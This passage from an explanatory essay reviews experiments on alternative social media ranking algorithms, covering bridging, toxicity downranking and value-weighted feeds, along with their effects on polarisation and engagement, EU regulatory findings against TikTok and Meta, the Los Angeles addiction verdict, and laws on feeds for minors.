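Suppose someone writes a moving account of losing their health insurance and ends it by insulting the other party. It might score 0.6 for bridging, 0.3 for divisive persuasion and 0.5 for toxicity. Subtracting half of each of the last two scores from the first gives 0.6 − 0.15 − 0.25 = 0.20. A polite question about the same law might score 0.4 for bridging and 0 for the other two, for a total of 0.40. Uprank Bridging would rank the account above the question, and the version with penalties would reverse that order.

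The other three rankings changed which posts people got:

- Diverse Approval replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to find valuable. The model gave each post a mark out of five for an average Republican and another for an average Democrat, and both had to be at least three. The researchers did not systematically check these marks.
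- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradict expectations about each side, such as news that Texas produces more solar power than California.
- Add News removed nothing. It inserted posts from 95 reliable news organisations, up to 15% of what a person saw in a day, on topics similar to those already in their feed.

The table shows the effect of each ranking. Polarisation and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes a day.

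| Ranking | Affective polarisation | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |

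Across all five rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had statistically significant effects individually. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points, from an average of roughly 40 to 38.5. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades. The fall therefore equals about two and a half years of growth, although it sounds smaller when given in points.

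The researchers measured user experience by asking people whether they had recently felt a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they considered bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. News can be depressing, and posts that contradict people's beliefs can be unpleasant. Add News also did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

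The evidence that people's experience got worse is statistically stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. Only the finding about experience would remain significant under a strict correction for testing eight survey outcomes. All five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, but they shared one comparison group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect on X with different participants, which is a better reason to believe that polarisation fell.

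The experiment that hid toxic posts made people more anxious and depressed. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic moved such posts down instead, which reduced polarisation. Its estimated effect on well-being was almost exactly zero, and precise enough to make a fall of 0.15 standard deviations unlikely. The two experiments used different questionnaires, and the second did not measure loneliness. Still, moving hostile posts down looks safer for readers than removing them.

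### Whether a platform would lose engagement

The researchers titled their announcement of the results *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms.

In the published totals for all five rankings, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site on desktop, so these would be changes of about −7%, −11% and +11%. But on every platform the totals are almost identical to the paper's separate figures for the two bridging rankings, so they probably leave out the other three. A simple average of the five gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. On either set of figures, time across the three platforms fell by only 1% or 2%.

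The researchers are roughly right about the total across the three sites, but no company owns all three. Meta would look at Facebook, where both of the rankings that clearly reduced polarisation also cut time by about 7%. That loss is about as large as the gain from hiding most adverts, which raised active time by 6% in the advertising experiment described earlier. A company that adopts changes for gains of a fraction of a percent is unlikely to accept a 7% loss voluntarily.

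On X, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic raised time spent by about 16%. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that the new rankings came as a relief. But Diverse Approval, which also aimed at calmer politics, cut time on X by about the same amount. Stray and colleagues say they do not know why the platforms differed. The extension did not record phone use, which is how most people use social media, so some of these changes may be people moving between devices.

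A platform could probably improve on these first attempts by refining the rankings with users over months of A/B tests, which the researchers had no chance to do. They also expect polarisation to fall further if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because it would cover phones, less polarised people would share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists would write for the new ranking. But a score that rewards compassion and personal stories also gives people a reason to fake both, just as ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles.

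The first real adopter of such rankings may be Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets its users choose among feeds built by other people. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, several members of the team are building open-source software that would bring the rankings there. Because Bluesky's users would have to choose them, researchers would learn little about people who never change a setting.

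### Ranking for agreement or accuracy

Rankings could have aims other than reducing polarisation. In a 2026 experiment described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, Jason Burton and colleagues tested whether rankings affect how accurate people's beliefs are. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted up, voted down or ignored 72 short posts arguing about six topics, including the regulation of social media, religion and forecasts about society.

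The researchers then used those votes to build feeds of three posts for 1,000 other people, who stated their beliefs before and after reading. Each person got one of five feeds:

| Ranking | Posts it favoured |
|---|---|
| Random | None |
| Engagement | Those that drew the most responses of any kind |
| Personalised engagement | Those approved by the person's own political side |
| Bridging | Those approved by both liberals and conservatives |
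| Intelligence | Those expected to make the group's beliefs more accurate |

The personalised engagement ranking left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking. They also rated its posts as more insightful. The bridging ranking increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics, and the intelligence ranking made factual judgements more accurate than either the random or the engagement ranking did.

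Asking people to rate the posts they get is a good way to correct for impulsive clicks, but people can sincerely call a post insightful when it has misled them. A feed built from stated preferences could therefore be more satisfying than an engagement feed without being any more truthful.

Participants read only three posts and restated their beliefs straight afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how long the changes last. The intelligence ranking would also be hard to run on a real platform. A company would have to estimate which posts make people more accurate before anyone knew the answer, and many political arguments are about values, which have no agreed answer.

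### Ranking by a person's own values

Another approach lets each user choose what the ranking should favour. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model scored how strongly each post on X expressed each value, from 0 to 6. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1. The software multiplied each post's scores by these weights and added the results, much as X does with its predictions of what users will do.

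Suppose someone sets the weight for caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and everything else to zero. A post about neighbours helping after a flood, rated 4 for caring and 0 for achievement, scores 4. A post boasting about a promotion, rated 1 for caring and 5 for achievement, scores 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. The formula doesn't use any prediction of what the person will do.

In the first experiment, 141 people saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed and had to say which one was ranked by a value they held strongly. They were right 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They recognised the feed ranked by caring 90% of the time, but did no better than chance with a value about not upsetting others. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised their feed 73% of the time if they had changed one value and 62% if they had changed several.

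The order of posts in these feeds had almost nothing in common with X's order. In X's ranking, values with a personal focus, such as pleasure and novelty, were more than two and a half times as strong as those with a social focus. When people set as many weights as they liked, posts about the welfare of others gained much more than posts about status or wealth.

The experiments by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues support the claim that people can tell a value-based feed from an engagement feed, but not the broader conclusion that current rankings do not reflect the values users want to see. People may recognise a feed without preferring it, and no participant used the new feed for a week. Any ranking that ignores predicted engagement will tend to look unrelated to X's order, whether or not it serves people better. X's engagement filter had also already selected the posts, so the experiments could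 only reorder them.

Setting the sliders also takes a lot of work, and some participants who could adjust all 19 found the choice overwhelming. People who use a feed to avoid making decisions are unlikely to set 19 sliders first, so most would probably keep the weights the company set.

### Three changes to the design and their costs

Most people keep default settings, so some reformers want platforms to turn off profiling (personalisation based on past behaviour) unless a user asks for it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest services to offer a feed without profiling, but they can keep the profiled feed as the default.

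This would be the most expensive change. In the 2020 election test, Facebook users with a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time there. If Facebook's advert load and prices stayed the same, it would lose about a fifth of its advertising revenue from each person who kept the new default. It could recover this by raising the load from 13% to a little over 16%, and users seem to mind adverts very little. A ban that also covered advert targeting would cost more, since badly matched adverts drive people away and are presumably worth less to advertisers.

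Users would lose something too. People who turned off TikTok's personalisation controlled their use better but enjoyed it less, and chronological feeds in 2020 contained more material from untrustworthy sources than ranked feeds did. If personalisation were only off by default, anyone who missed the old feed could turn it back on.

A company would give up much less by running a long-term holdout, in which it withholds its engagement-raising changes from a small random group for a year or more and then compares that group with everyone else. If those changes raise viewing by 5% and the group contains 1% of users, the company gives up 0.05% of its total viewing. It would need about 6,300 survey answers from each group to detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being, and any large platform could collect that many.

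When the company runs a test, it should withhold features that raise engagement rather than protections such as the filter for repetitive sad videos that TikTok withheld. It needs to track sleep, regret and later recommendations as well as time spent, since a feature can backfire by changing what the feed recommends, as the celebrity sleep reminders did. The larger risk to the company may be legal, because the test may show that its product harms people, and lawyers can then use the results in court.

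A third proposal is to give survey answers more weight in the ranking score, which YouTube and Facebook already do to some extent. Suppose a feed can show one of two videos:

| | Expected viewing | Chance the viewer will say it was worth watching |
|---|---|---|
| Video A | 60 seconds | 30% |
| Video B | 45 seconds | 70% |

If a satisfied viewer counts as much as *w* seconds of viewing, A scores 60 + 0.3*w* and B scores 45 + 0.7*w*, so B ranks higher when *w* is above 37.5. By showing B, the company loses a quarter of the viewing time for this slot, but the viewer is more than twice as likely to be satisfied. Some of the lost time may return later if satisfied people stay with the app for longer. In the experiment with recommended articles, when the articles matched people's ideal preferences, people were less likely to choose them but slightly keener to use the service again. Surveys would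 not catch everything, since some people found misleading posts insightful.

### Why companies rarely act alone

A company that makes its feed less gripping risks losing its users' time to competitors. In the experiments described earlier, people spent more time on other sites and apps when researchers hid toxic posts from them, and also when they gave up Facebook.

Consider two rival platforms that each have 100 units of viewing time. The table gives platform A's time under invented but plausible assumptions.

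| | B keeps its ranking | B changes too |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its ranking | 100 | 106 |
| A changes its ranking | 92 | 98 |

Whatever company B does, company A gets more of people's time by keeping its ranking, and the same is true for B. If only A changes its ranking, it loses 8 units of time, most of them to B. If both change, each loses 2, because people can't switch to a more gripping feed. Both companies would still lose time, so they are unlikely to agree to change. But under a rule that covers both, each would lose only a quarter of what it would lose by changing alone.

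The argument for regulation is weaker when a change also benefits the company, because companies already have a reason to look for such changes. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic might increase the time people spend on X, and Facebook's users eventually spent more time there when it sent fewer notifications. Regulation matters more for changes that benefit users but hurt the company, which companies will tend to avoid even when their own tests show the benefit.

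### The European cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, has begun to treat feed design as a legal matter. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay and its highly personalised recommender (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In July it reached a similar view of Facebook and Instagram, whose addictive design it considers a breach of the act (Moon, 2026, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*; Euronews, 2026, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*).

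On 6 November 2026 the Commission turned to TikTok's ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said they were "addressing a business model" and believed this was the first enforcement action of its kind anywhere.

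The case rests on Article 34 of the act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their systems create, and Article 35, which requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against those risks. The Commission's evidence includes TikTok's own risk assessments, which had identified some of the problems. But investigators concluded that TikTok had not analysed these problems properly or put adequate safeguards in place.

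This case is easier to make than one about harm, because the Commission only has to show that TikTok neglected a foreseeable risk, not that the feed made a particular teenager depressed. The audit with automated accounts is good evidence that TikTok's feed narrows quickly, and the same process can happen with harmful subjects. TikTok's 2021 filter also shows that the company knew of the risk and had at least one way to reduce it.

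TikTok users can already press the "Not Interested" button, which worked well in the same audit, but someone who is miserable may not think to search a menu for it.

The findings on addictive design cover features backed by very different levels of evidence. The Netflix experiment suggests that autoplay lengthens viewing, but researchers have hardly tested how much time infinite scroll adds. If the Commission requires TikTok or Meta to change both features, it could learn a good deal about the effect of each by making the companies introduce the changes at different times for randomly chosen users and publish the results.

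None of these findings is final. TikTok can examine and challenge the evidence, and Meta can also reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. Holt (2026) reports in *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* that the Commission also expects TikTok to change how the For You page works.

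### The Los Angeles verdict

American courts have considered the same features in lawsuits for damages. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube responsible for damage to the mental health of a young woman who says her addiction to their platforms began in childhood. The jury awarded her $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

That sum is trivial for both companies, but the case was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers judge what many similar claims are worth. It also concerned the design of the services. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so lawyers have an incentive to argue that the product, rather than any particular video, caused the harm.

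Meta and YouTube asked the judge for a new trial or for a judgment in their favour despite the verdict (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies then appealed, so a higher court could still overturn the verdict. ABC News reported Meta's appeal on 10 July (*Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026) and YouTube's on 15 July (*YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

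A civil jury decides whether a company more likely than not harmed one person, so a verdict about one heavy user does not show how many others were harmed. Such a verdict is consistent with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments, because an average near zero can include a few people who were badly harmed. The evidence that heavy use resembles drug addiction is weak, but a jury can find a product "addictive" in the everyday sense without settling that question.

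### Opt-outs and laws for minors

Australia's proposed right to opt out of algorithms would let people refuse personalised recommendations. Its effect would depend mostly on the details. If users have to find a setting, few are likely to use it. Many people in the Netflix experiment had left autoplay on although they did not like it. With so few users opting out, the right would have little effect on platforms. It would mainly benefit people who already know they want a different feed.

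Some American states have gone further for children by reversing the default. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving under-18s a feed based on data about them or sending them notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules for applying it. She published a draft in September 2025.

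California passed a similar law, SB 976, in September 2024. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, sued to block it, arguing that choosing and ordering posts is speech protected by the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand for now but blocked a rule about hiding like counts. From 1 January 2027, the law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to work out who is a minor, instead of acting only when they already know.

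The states justify these laws mainly by citing the risks of addiction and harm to young people's mental health. Experiments partly support this reasoning. Turning off TikTok's personalisation reduced problematic use but did not measurably improve mental health. Leaving Instagram slightly improved young women's mood, but that was the effect of giving up the whole app, not just its recommendations. Hardly any of the experiments included children, so legislators have had to extrapolate from adults.

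A feed limited to followed accounts would work better on some apps than on others. On Instagram, a teenager would see more from their friends, if those friends still post. On TikTok, where many people follow few accounts they know, a teenager might find little to watch and switch to another service, perhaps one the law doesn't cover. Teenagers would also probably keep following accounts they had added while the algorithm was on, as people did in the X experiment.

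Age checks burden adults too, because a platform cannot identify minors without estimating or checking everyone's age. Turning profiling off by default for all users would avoid this, but it would cost platforms far more, and many adults would turn profiling back on.
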